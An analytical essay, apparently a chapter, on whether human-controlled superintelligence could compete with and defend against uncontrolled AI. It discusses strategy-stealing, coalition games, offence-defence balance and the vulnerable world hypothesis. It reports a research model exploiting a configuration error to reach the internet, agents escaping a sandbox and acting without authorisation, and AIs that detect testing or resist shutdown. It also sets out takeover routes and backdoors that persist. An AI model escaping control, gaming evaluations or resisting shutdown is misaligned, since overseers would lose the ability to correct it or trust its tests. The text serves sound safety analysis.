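Strict safety standards require many tests. If a system fails with probability q on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 per cent when n is 3/q. *Counting the Bandages* therefore recommends about 3/q clean audits, where q is the highest acceptable error rate, before anyone claims that a kind of work needs no review. An acceptable error rate of one in a hundred requires 300 audits, and one in a million requires three million.

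A developer with enough computers could run three million trials at once, so the number alone might not cause much delay. But the trials must also resemble real use. A superintelligence that could tell when people were testing it might pass every trial and misbehave afterwards, so no number of trials would be enough. The developer would then need other evidence, perhaps from studying the system's internal workings, and might wait a long time for it.

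Leading developers accepted some delay for the sake of control in 2026. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models meant for release. The company announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

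OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environment. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's software that let them reach the live internet, and the company fixed these before resuming training.

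Competitors kept releasing models. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 two days later. During the September pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, as Reuters and 9to5Google reported. These releases suggest that one developer's pause doesn't lead the others to stop. They don't measure what OpenAI lost, because the companies must have begun work on these models long before.

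The 11-day delay was small, less than a tenth of the four months of progress that separated the ten best models in the 2025 comparison by Ho and colleagues. If resources double every year, an 11-day delay lowers the careful side's relative size by about 2 per cent. If they double every month, the reduction is 22 per cent, so pauses that have little effect today could become a large disadvantage in a much faster economy.

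NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI also barred internet access during the training of its frontier models, a change that could last. If models learn more slowly without the internet, the ban slows progress for as long as it is in force, and even a small slowdown could eventually outweigh the 11 days. But uncontrolled access also caused problems. The Tribune reports that OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

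### Capabilities that developers lose or hold back

Training an AI to behave safely can make it worse at other things. Researchers call this loss the safety tax or alignment tax. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured it on s1.1-32B, an open model trained to reason at length before answering. The model was trained further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. When each refusal followed a short, fixed piece of reasoning, the share of harmful answers in later tests fell from 60.4 to 0.8 per cent, but average accuracy on three maths and science benchmarks fell from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent. When the examples contained long reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3 per cent, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8 per cent of the time.

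Halving a model's accuracy to make it safer would be crippling, but better methods have since avoided most of that loss. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step they computed the change to the model that would most improve safety, gₛ, and the change that would most improve reasoning, gᵣ. If the dot product gₛ · gᵣ is negative, the two changes conflict, and the method replaces gₛ with gₛ − (gₛ · gᵣ / ‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ, which removes only the part that would damage reasoning.

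On a model with 14 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 65.8 to 94.3 and the average score for general ability rose from 73.4 to 73.8. On a model with 671 billion parameters, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

Other work supports this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic examples to a model's initial training data only marginally affected its general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. So the large losses of 2025 came at least partly from crude training methods. But these experiments mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb might still resist being switched off.

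The tax could also change as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) describes the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target as B = aN^α, where N is the model's size. If α is 0.6, a model a thousand times larger needs about 63 times the effort, so the effort's share of a budget that grows in proportion to N falls by a factor of 16. If α is 1.2, the larger model needs about 4,000 times the effort, and the share quadruples.

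Canale estimated from public data an α of 0.60 for the compute needed to make small text classifiers resist attack. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes that models expressed. All three values are below 1, which is encouraging, but in the pilot the effort rose more steeply among the larger models. The result for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was too uncertain to classify.

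The pilot also included a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the behaviour, but general safety training without that knowledge failed to do so at four of the five model sizes. This result may be the most relevant to superintelligence, because the most dangerous faults would be ones nobody knew to look for. Canale makes no claim about how any of these costs behave in today's leading models, let alone in a superintelligence.

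If developers can't verify that a capability is safe, they can refuse to use it. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. An actor that makes this choice gives up the difference between the best system it has and the best one it trusts. If verification always takes an extra six months, the trusted system stays six months behind, and in the growth model this is a single delay. But if some valuable capabilities can never be verified, the gap may widen every year as rivals find more of them.

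### Forbidden strategies and fragile people

The owners of a controlled superintelligence would probably forbid it some profitable strategies, such as deceiving customers, breaking into computers or copying itself without permission. They would lose whatever those strategies would have earned. They may also lose some harmless options, because rules that block bad actions tend to block similar good ones. When Sun and colleagues tested their method on a smaller model, refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.7 to 22.3 per cent even with extra training to prevent them, and to 47.7 per cent without it. A superintelligence should be much better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, so these refusals could become rarer as systems improve.

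Honesty can also be an advantage, because people lend to, trade with and work for those they trust. A rival that cheats may lose more than it gains while others can detect and punish cheating. If they can't, the outcome depends on whether an obedient system can find permitted strategies that work nearly as well as cheating.

An uncontrolled rival can also avoid the expense of keeping people alive. Food, housing and medicine for a population of constant size are a fixed cost. If they take up 10 per cent of output at first and output doubles every year, they take up less than 0.01 per cent after ten years, so keeping people alive hardly affects long-run growth. The cost would be higher if people wanted ever more for themselves.

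Protecting the environment people need could slow growth much more. Nearly all the energy industry uses ends up as heat. If energy use doubled every year and the energy came from sources such as fusion, waste heat after six years would equal about 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. It would warm the planet roughly as much as all human emissions so far, and four years later the effect would be sixteen times stronger. Controlled actors would have to stop expanding on Earth within a few years or move their industry into space. The move might delay them only once, after which they could grow as fast as anyone. But a rival that stayed on Earth and kept growing would make the planet uninhabitable, and people would have to stop it by force or leave.

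## Whether obedient systems can copy what their rivals do

An obedient superintelligence might be able to do whatever an uncontrolled rival does and pass the gains to its owners. If so, people who start with most of the world's resources could keep most of them, and the economic half of premise 2 would be false. Christiano (2019) developed this reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, six years after his exchange with Wei Dai about singletons. He assumes that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, humans with similar resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence, meaning resources and power they can later use for many different ends. Unlike an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, people don't yet know what they want in the long run, so they need this flexibility.

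The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some games the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could have used it instead, without watching the opponent and copying its moves. Christiano likewise imagines an obedient AI searching for good plans in the same way as the unaligned AI, rather than copying what it does.

Dai wrote in a comment on Christiano's post that if the assumption is false and too hard to make true, it would make more sense to seek a lead large enough to take over the world and prevent unaligned AIs, or to get the world's governments to jointly prevent them.

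### Ninety-nine groups against one

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could split into 99 groups, each as well resourced and as effective as the AI. By symmetry, each group should expect as much influence as the AI, so humans should end up with 99 per cent of the influence.

Christiano took this argument from Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, who had proved a version of it. Taylor (2017), in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, considers games in which players each choose an action and then divide a total of 1. The games are symmetric, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. Suppose a coalition contains at least k/(k + 1) of the players, where k is a whole number, and the others form one opposing group. For any strategy the opposing group uses, the coalition has a strategy that wins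 at least k/(k + 1) of the total on average.

To prove this, Taylor divides the coalition into k teams the size of the opposing group, perhaps with a few players left over. Each team independently uses the opposing group's strategy. All k + 1 groups then expect the same share, which can't exceed 1/(k + 1), and the coalition gets everything the opposing group doesn't. Because the teams act independently, humans wouldn't have to coordinate on a larger scale than the AI does.

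They would have to be the majority, though. Taylor also describes a symmetric game in which a majority takes almost everything. Each player chooses one of a huge number of actions, and those who chose the most popular action split the total. The majority secretly agrees on an action, which outsiders almost never guess. So if uncontrolled systems ever held more than half of all resources, humans could no longer count on a share proportional to the resources they held.

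Even a majority may get less than its size suggests. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar into a pot that the smaller group divides equally. Two allies who pick different colours always profit from the other three. Together they gain $3 if the three all pick the same colour and 50 cents if the three split. A commenter on Taylor's post noted that results like this mean her bound can't be improved. With a majority of 99 to 1, the shortfall is too small to matter.

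Taylor pointed out a bigger problem with applying the theorem, which assumes that all players choose from the same actions. Real actors have different locations, allies and property, so a group of humans would have to work out the equivalent of the AI's strategy for their own position. She thought it was not obvious how to do this.

Humans also have to get 99 per cent of resources in the first place. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Christiano's post, agreed that humans would probably keep that share if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting each other. But he mostly worried that people would fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AIs, which he expected to get most of the resources. The singleton argument assumes that one actor has solved alignment, so the question is what share of resources that actor and others like it hold when the first uncontrolled system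 appears.

Christiano gives informal reasons to think the symmetry roughly holds outside Taylor's games. He says most ways of gathering resources work equally well whoever owns the resources. He also thinks present decisions hardly affect the total available. They might bring forward the settlement of space by decades, but astronomical events take billions of years, so people are mainly competing over shares of that total.

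He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. On the Alignment Forum, where he published the post, 23 readers estimated the probability that the approximation is good enough. Their answers ranged from 5 to 75 per cent, with a median of 28. They were self-selected and gave quick judgements, but they were familiar with the subject, and the assumption is far from a consensus.

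### Failures that remain when every system obeys

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The table shows those most directly relevant to human control, and whether each would remain if every system in human hands obeyed perfectly.

| Failure | If human-held systems obey perfectly | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| People can build smart AIs but not aligned ones | Disappears | The most important failure |
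| Humans are easy to kill | Persists | A real extra liability, with workable but unpleasant defences |
| Humans are easy to persuade | Persists | Could become a huge liability |
| A minority threatens to destroy everything | Persists | Uncertain, could be a big deal |
| Some actors don't mind risking catastrophe | Persists | Probably not a big deal |
| AIs with simple goals cooperate more easily | Persists in part | Probably not a big problem |
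| Humans spend resources on other things | Persists | Probably small, though he isn't confident |

Obedience makes the human weaknesses worse. An attacker has to defeat a paperclip maximiser to stop it, but may only have to kill an obedient system's owner or change the owner's mind. An uncontrolled AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on. But machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so they may be more fragile than people.

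In the extreme, people could wait in cold storage while their AIs compete. Christiano thinks this would work but will almost certainly not be necessary. But it would suspend human control, since people in cold storage can't direct, correct or stop their AIs.

Owners could protect themselves from manipulation by talking to other people only under very strict conditions, but many would refuse to live like that. Persuasion may also favour some goals over others. If a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, wins converts more easily than a subtle one, supporters of the subtle one can't copy that advantage.

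Threats could change the division of resources much faster than economic growth could. Christiano imagines that 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99 per cent can't copy this strategy. If they gave in, the minority's share would multiply by fifty at once.

Reckless actors can use productive technologies that might kill everyone. Christiano worries less about this because causing extinction should be much easier for someone who is trying to do it than for someone who merely accepts the risk. Dai replied that some people do want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build an AI with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

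### A race in which the cautious side gives up

Dai later illustrated the problem with a small game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each assigns a value of 3 to its own victory and 0 to a disaster in which both lose. A assigns 2 to a victory by B, but B assigns 0 to a victory by A.

A moves first and can press a button, surrender or pass the button to B, who then has the same options. If A presses it, there is a 60 per cent chance that A wins and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

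If A passes, B gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 by pressing and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by passing, so B presses. That leaves A with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A could get 1.8 by pressing first, but surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. B wins without taking a risk, and A can't copy B's strategy because B doesn't care about A's victory the way A cares about B's.

Taylor's theorem doesn't apply here because the payoffs don't add up to a fixed total. A's expected payoff would rise to 2.5 if someone stopped both players from pressing. B would never agree to that, since A's surrender gives B the full 3.

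The game fits a race between two human groups better than a race against an uncontrolled AI. A surrenders only if B's victory is worth more than 1.8 to A. People who think an uncontrolled AI's victory is worth almost nothing would press the button instead, accepting a 40 per cent chance of disaster to keep a 60 per cent chance of winning.

One reply to Dai defended the narrower claim that once people have solved alignment, those who care mainly about long-run resources are in a nearly fixed-sum contest, with a few exceptions. Another reply attributed only two of Christiano's eleven failures to the contest not being fixed-sum. The narrower claim seems reasonable for ordinary economic competition, but the exceptions include threats of mutual destruction, which are what people would most fear from an uncontrolled superintelligence.

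### Cooperation and spending

AIs whose goals are easy to write down might combine into one large coalition that pursues an exact compromise. Humans who hold 99 per cent of resources might not be able to form 99 equally efficient coalitions, because they don't know exactly what they want. Obedient AIs could help their owners negotiate, but they couldn't write down goals that the owners haven't settled. Christiano suggests people could hold lotteries to concentrate influence, divide a joint venture's output before deciding how to use it, or keep a right to vote against particular uses.

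People also care about things other than influence. If an AI with 1 per cent of resources spends everything on the distant future and humans spend only a tenth of their 99 per cent on it, the AI's share of influence could rise to about 9 per cent. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which is right if people put a tenth of their wealth into a fund that reinvests everything it earns. But if they consume part of their income every year, they keep falling further behind.

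### Owners who make mistakes

Dai's main objection to Christiano is that people make mistakes about how to reach their own goals, and a system that defers to them will go along with those mistakes. Dai expected such a system to do much worse than one that understood its owner's true goals and pursued them with superhuman planning, especially if unaligned AIs could exploit the mistakes. He called this a tension between competitiveness and corrigibility (accepting human correction).

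He compared the owner to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may see that the opponent is taking better positions, but can't do anything about it except let another program choose all the moves.

Christiano answered that the owner doesn't have to choose the strategy. Someone who orders an AI to start a car company may have picked a bad business, but someone who asks it to make money and ensure that they stay in control of the profits leaves that choice to the AI. More generally, he wanted the system to follow the owner's preferences on reflection, or roughly what the owner would want after thinking carefully. The owner may not know which resources will be useful, but would still want the system to collect them. If rivals are gathering something more valuable, the system should conclude that its owner would want it too.

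Dai then raised the problem that a system would resist being shut down if it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its owner would prefer on reflection to let it run. Christiano replied that "remaining in control" also has to refer to preferences on reflection. He thought a system that understood humans well should be right on average when it decided not to defer, but that people might still want to enforce deference in every case, to be safe.

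A system that resists being switched off is not under human control, even if it has good reasons and is sure its owner is wrong. So Christiano's reply preserves control only if people actually enforce deference in every case.

They would then lose some competitiveness, but perhaps only a little. The owner could set a broad goal, leave the methods to the system and keep an off switch that always works. Similarly, an investor's right to dismiss a fund manager at any time lowers returns only if the investor panics and dismisses a good one. A rival superintelligence might try to cause such a panic, for example by making a sound plan look like treachery, so Dai's objection still has some force.

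### Competitors who can't be bargained with

Even a perfectly obedient system could be handicapped by its owner's values. In a talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates labour from the values that direct it and the things those values favour. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' concern directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith thinks human labour will be wildly uncompetitive in the long run. But humans could lose every job to machines and still keep control if human values directed the machines' work.

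Carlsmith then asks which values could survive unrestricted competition. Some competition leaves everyone worse off, as when two countries build huge arsenals because each fears the other's. Both would prefer to stop, and he is optimistic that actors will avoid much of this waste by agreement.

A model in Dai's thread shows how large the waste could be. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy by burning part of what they own. If they burn amounts a and b, the first player ends up with (0.5 − a) + a/(a + b). In equilibrium each burns 0.25, so together they destroy half of the first galaxy and split the second evenly. Both would be better off if they agreed to burn nothing and still split the second galaxy evenly.

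Carlsmith's harder case is what he calls a "locust", an agent that wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. A paperclip maximiser would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would willingly agree to a slower race. The locust has no reason to agree, because burning resources quickly is part of what it wants.

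In Dai's model, a locust and its opponent each start with 0.5 of the first galaxy, and the locust would burn all of its share. An opponent who wants to keep resources then does best by burning about 0.21, which wins 29 per cent of the second galaxy. The opponent finishes with 0.59 and the locust with 0.71. The opponent could copy the locust and win half of the second galaxy, but it would have nothing left of the first and would finish with less, only 0.5. An opponent who looked further ahead might still burn more than 0.21 to keep the locust from growing.

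Carlsmith mentions other values that may be a handicap. Actors who stop to reflect could lose to actors who don't, and a cruel political system might outcompete a free one. He notes that free societies have been highly competitive for only about a hundred years, which is little evidence of how they would fare against every possible system.

He also admits that he is choosing the rival to suit the argument. Some possible value system probably has an advantage over human values, but perhaps nobody will ever build a locust. Still, competition may push agents toward such values, because an agent that comes to value growth for its own sake may outgrow one that values it only as a means.

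Locust values and lack of control can occur separately. An obedient superintelligence whose owner wanted only expansion would act like a locust while remaining under human control. An uncontrolled AI that wanted paperclips might keep a bargain. Carlsmith's argument therefore supports restricting certain goals no matter who holds them, which goes further than stopping uncontrolled systems. He believes the best futures would require a good deal of such restriction, even though he finds the necessary power frightening.

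### Whether settled space is easy to defend

Locusts would be less dangerous if they couldn't take what others already held. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and estimated that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith said people often tell him they are confident about this, but he didn't share their confidence.

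One argument in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's talk is that space favours defenders, because everything is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly. Whoever settles a region first could protect it with a small fraction of its resources, unless an attacker used far more. If this is right, controlled systems that grew slowly could keep the regions they had settled, even as their share of the total shrank. One counterargument is that the most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge an attack. Their owners would then have to use less efficient ones, so defence would take more resources than the first argument assumes.

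Easy defence also protects whoever reaches a region first, including an uncontrolled AI. Another commenter worried that nobody could then intervene in a region whose rulers caused terrible suffering.

The outcome would depend heavily on the first wave of settlement. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in Dai's thread that locusts would gain little in this race, because anyone could send a huge number of probes at close to the speed of light with a tiny fraction of their resources. Using more energy to go faster does bring diminishing returns. Over a million light years, a probe at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light arrives about 9,100 years before one at 99 per cent and needs about 3.5 times the energy. Reaching 99.99 per cent more than triples the energy again but saves only another 900 years. Dai accepted the point about speed but suggested that locusts could send more colony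 ships and warships instead.

People who control their AIs might not join the race. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* notes that companies, police forces or armies may control the systems that protect everyone else. Settling space might lie outside their mandate, or the people in charge might oppose it. An unrestrained rival could then use a strategy that human-controlled systems were able to copy but not allowed to.

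Well-defended borders would not protect against vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest energy state of empty space. In *Destroying the universe*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) explain that the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They estimate about a 25 per cent chance that a civilisation could trigger it deliberately, but consider this very unlikely with only the resources of the solar system.

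In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone argues that spreading through the galaxy would make such a disaster almost inevitable, because hundreds of thousands of independent actors might each be able to cause one. Stone thinks only an extremely widespread and effective system of government could prevent it. If the physics allows vacuum decay, this is a good argument for "everywhere and indefinitely" in premise 4. But it applies to obedient systems as much as to uncontrolled ones, and it gives little reason to set up a singleton before anyone leaves the solar system.

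### Stopping a minority without copying it

At the end of his post, Christiano says that humans who hold most of the world's resources don't have to match a dangerous minority, because they "can simply stop" it. He relies on the majority's power to intervene elsewhere too. He suggests that the majority could tax savers if AIs gain influence by saving more than humans do. If unscrupulous actors pull ahead, he thinks the strategy-stealing assumption probably fails unless the majority can agree to crush them.

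So his defence of strategy-stealing depends on enforcement, at least where copying fails. But a coalition could do the enforcing. Several states could each keep their own superintelligence, act together against an uncontrolled one and otherwise leave each other alone. They would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and not every state would need to join. If humans hold 99 per cent of resources and the owners of half of that share take part, the coalition still has almost 50 times the resources of the uncontrolled side.

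Greater resources don't guarantee that the coalition will act. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that smaller groups have less reason to contribute to public goods such as preventing extinction, because they benefit from the larger groups' efforts. A coalition could also fail to find a hidden project, even if it had far more resources than the project's owners.

How quickly the coalition has to act depends on the rival. In the growth model, it has plenty of time if the rival grows only slightly faster. If the rival could soon destroy the world, the coalition has to act before the rival can threaten to do so. Its members would then have to look for dangerous projects continuously and agree in advance on what to do when they found one. If they also gave a joint body the power to enter any laboratory and shut it down, they would have created something close to a single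 enforcer, although each state could still govern itself in everything else.

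## Whether a controlled superintelligence could defend against an uncontrolled one

A coalition with fifty times its rival's resources can still lose if attacking is much cheaper than defending. A rival that can kill the people in charge or disable their systems doesn't need to outgrow the coalition first. How large a lead the coalition needs depends on the offence-defence balance. A fifty-to-one lead is ample if withstanding a $1 million attack costs $10 million, but far too small if it costs $1 billion.

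The balance also depends on the attacker's goal. To end human control altogether, a rival would have to kill the humans in charge and everyone who could take over from them, seize or disable the systems that obey them, or persuade them to give up control. Even after an attack that killed a billion people, the survivors might still be able to direct their superintelligences. So for military contests, premise 3 (that losing ends human control) is true only of attacks from which the controlled side can't recover.

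Seizing an opponent's computers would be especially effective, because it takes resources from one side and gives them to the other. If a coalition had 50 units of computing power and a rival had 1, a rival that seized half of the coalition's would have 26 units and the coalition would have 25.

A rival might not need superior intelligence to defeat people. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources. But the argument applies much less strongly to people who have their own superintelligence, because they can run many copies too.

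### How the balance differs between kinds of attack

Otto Barten argued in 2023 that offence would probably win. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) examine in more detail whether obedient AIs could stop an AI capable of taking over the world. They consider two kinds of takeover. In one, the AI works its way into the economy and perhaps the government, hides its aims and strikes when it is ready. In the other, it attacks early from inside the laboratory, perhaps because it expects its developer to replace it and prefers a small chance of success to certain defeat.

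| Kind of attack | Present balance, according to Barten and Martin | What could help defenders | A major uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Strongly favours attack | Fast detection, locally made countermeasures | Whether detection can keep up with new pathogens |
| Cyber | Moderately favours attack | Mathematical proofs that code is correct, automatic repairs | Whether such proofs can cover large systems |
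| Mass propaganda | Unclear, may favour attack | Tools that check claims and detect manipulation | Whether true claims tend to win |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | AI advisers loyal to the person | Whether an AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical | Depends on the situation | Surveillance, hardened infrastructure, rapid response | Whether someone invents a new kind of weapon |

The balance between attack and defense depends on the kind of attack. A disease spreads by itself, and the defender has to protect billions of bodies that nobody can quickly redesign. Software is easier to change, and one repair can protect every copy of a program. Physical attacks usually need factories and materials, so the side with more industry has a direct advantage, and the defender may see the preparations.

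Persuasion is a particular problem for controlled systems, because an owner who refuses to listen to anyone is hard to manipulate but also hard to warn when the system is making a mistake.

Barten and Martin call their assessments speculative. They used AI to help write as much as half of the study, and one reader found it long and vague for the number of ideas in it. The table is best read as a list of what needs investigating.

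Their "single domain theorem" is a more useful contribution. It says that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover. This is close to being true by definition. It means that excellent cybersecurity can't make up for hopeless defences against biological attack. Defenders often hope to combine several imperfect layers of protection, but this works much less well if attackers can bypass some of them. If four independent layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks, only one attack in 10,000 gets through all four, but one in ten gets through on a route that avoids three of them.

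The study concludes that the overall balance is uncertain, and that other people's AIs might remain an existential threat even after someone solves alignment.

### What a defender is allowed to do

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that powerful good AGIs would often fail to protect the world from bad ones. Artificial general intelligences (AGIs) are AIs with broad abilities comparable to a person's. Attack may be easier than defence, the good AGIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them do what is necessary. Some bad AGIs may also be impossible to stop once they exist.

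Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options he sees are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, letting friendly AGIs defend the world without accepting human correction, or building a massive defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. He thinks none of these is likely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AGIs aggressively.

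Friendly AGIs that don't accept correction might keep people safe, but people would no longer control them. The other two measures both look like an enforcer, so Byrnes's argument supports premise 4. But if the difficulty is getting permission, prevention by a singleton may be even harder than defence, because a government that won't let its AI break into a foreign laboratory during an attack is unlikely to let it shut down every foreign laboratory in advance.

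Barten and Martin examine how the law could limit a controlled superintelligence's defense against an uncontrolled one. The uncontrolled system can steal money, deceive people and break into any computer it can reach, while the controlled system's owners are liable for what it does. A security company running the controlled system could protect its clients' computers but could legally do little outside them. The police may have to wait for a crime before using it, and stop at the border. An army could use it abroad but might start a war. If the uncontrolled system could take over by lawful persuasion alone, the police might never have grounds to intervene.

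A lawful defender also has some advantages. It can openly use money, staff and communication networks, and it may have the public's trust and the cooperation of the authorities. Governments can change the law to give defensive AI broader powers, although Barten and Martin warn that those powers could themselves threaten citizens.

How much the law matters probably depends on the speed of the attack. A parliament can pass emergency legislation during an attack that unfolds over months, but if the attack takes hours, defenders can use only the legal powers they already have. They also have to identify the attacker, and OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

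### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some weapons might be so cheap and destructive that no defence would be good enough. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, proposed in 2019, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population or halving world output for more than a decade.

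Bostrom distinguishes several ways a technology could make the world vulnerable. It might let a small group cause mass destruction, as would be possible if anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen. It might give powerful states a strong reason to strike first. It might give millions of people a reason to each do a little harm that adds up to devastation. Or it might carry a danger that nobody discovers until it is too late.

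He discusses two main remedies. With preventive policing, states can monitor people closely enough to stop almost any individual or small group before they act. With effective global governance, the world can reliably solve problems that need cooperation between states. Policing addresses the kitchen bomb, while governance addresses the first strike and the accumulating harm. The world would need both if one state's failure to police its own territory could doom everyone else.

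A superintelligence that a small group could build cheaply and nobody could defend against would be like the kitchen bomb. Bostrom's remedies for that case come close to a singleton. But his threshold for catastrophe is much lower than the end of human control. People would have excellent reasons to prevent a technology that would probably kill 15 per cent of them, even if the survivors would still control their AIs.

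Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, uses the hypothesis in *ASI existential risk* (2025) to argue that aligning superintelligence is not enough. His term "recipe for ruin" means a cheap technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of people. He argues that understanding nature deeply will lead to dangerous discoveries as well as useful ones. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that does brilliant science could therefore find recipes for ruin far sooner than people would.

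Developers can train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars to make an open model much more helpful with dangerous biology. Militaries and some open-source groups may not want the restrictions at all. Nielsen adds that alignment research makes AI easier to sell, which brings these dangers sooner.

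He argues that the power a superintelligence confers is dangerous whoever uses it, though he doesn't deny that an AI could escape human control. One of his examples is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with chemical and biological weapons programmes, some of whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. If such a cult had a perfectly obedient superintelligence, it could kill everyone without ever losing control of the system.

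If Nielsen is right, an enforcer that stopped only uncontrolled systems would leave the world in danger. But governments might not have to stop every rival superintelligence. Nielsen mentions Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, who believed a bomb could be made in a very simple way. At least two people later worked out plausible designs, but fissile material is hard to get. When a weapon needs a scarce ingredient, governments can control the ingredient without controlling everyone who knows how to make the weapon.

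Scientists can also choose not to pursue dangerous research. Nielsen describes how researchers working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that might evade natural immune defences, publicly abandoned the work after recognising the danger. This restraint is far more reliable when only a few experts could do the work than when anyone with a superintelligence could.

Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that society will keep adapting, with screening, policing and help from superintelligence. He expects this to work well at first but fail if abilities jump faster than institutions can respond. Nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen thinks it likely, but describes a long exchange with someone he greatly respects who thinks it extremely unlikely.

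### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, is much more hopeful. He set out his general view in the essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin favours defensive acceleration, or speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) lists four categories of these technologies, including physical resilience, such as fortifications and the Starlink satellite network, and defence against disease.

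In 2025 Buterin applied this to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its worse ending, an uncontrolled AI takes over the world and kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) republished Buterin's criticism with Kokotajlo's comments.

Buterin mainly objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

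Buterin gives a rough calculation for airborne diseases. Epidemiologists use R₀ for the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out if measures push this number below 1. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, instant testing and quarantine threefold, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, and he gives a range of 10 to 20 for the total reduction.

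He says this would stop even measles. By the usual estimates, measles has an R₀ of about 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut would only just be enough and a tenfold cut would not. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures don't overlap and that nearly everyone adopts them. An attacker could also prepare for defences it knew about. Still, the calculation shows that several modest measures can combine into a strong defence without anyone predicting the particular disease.

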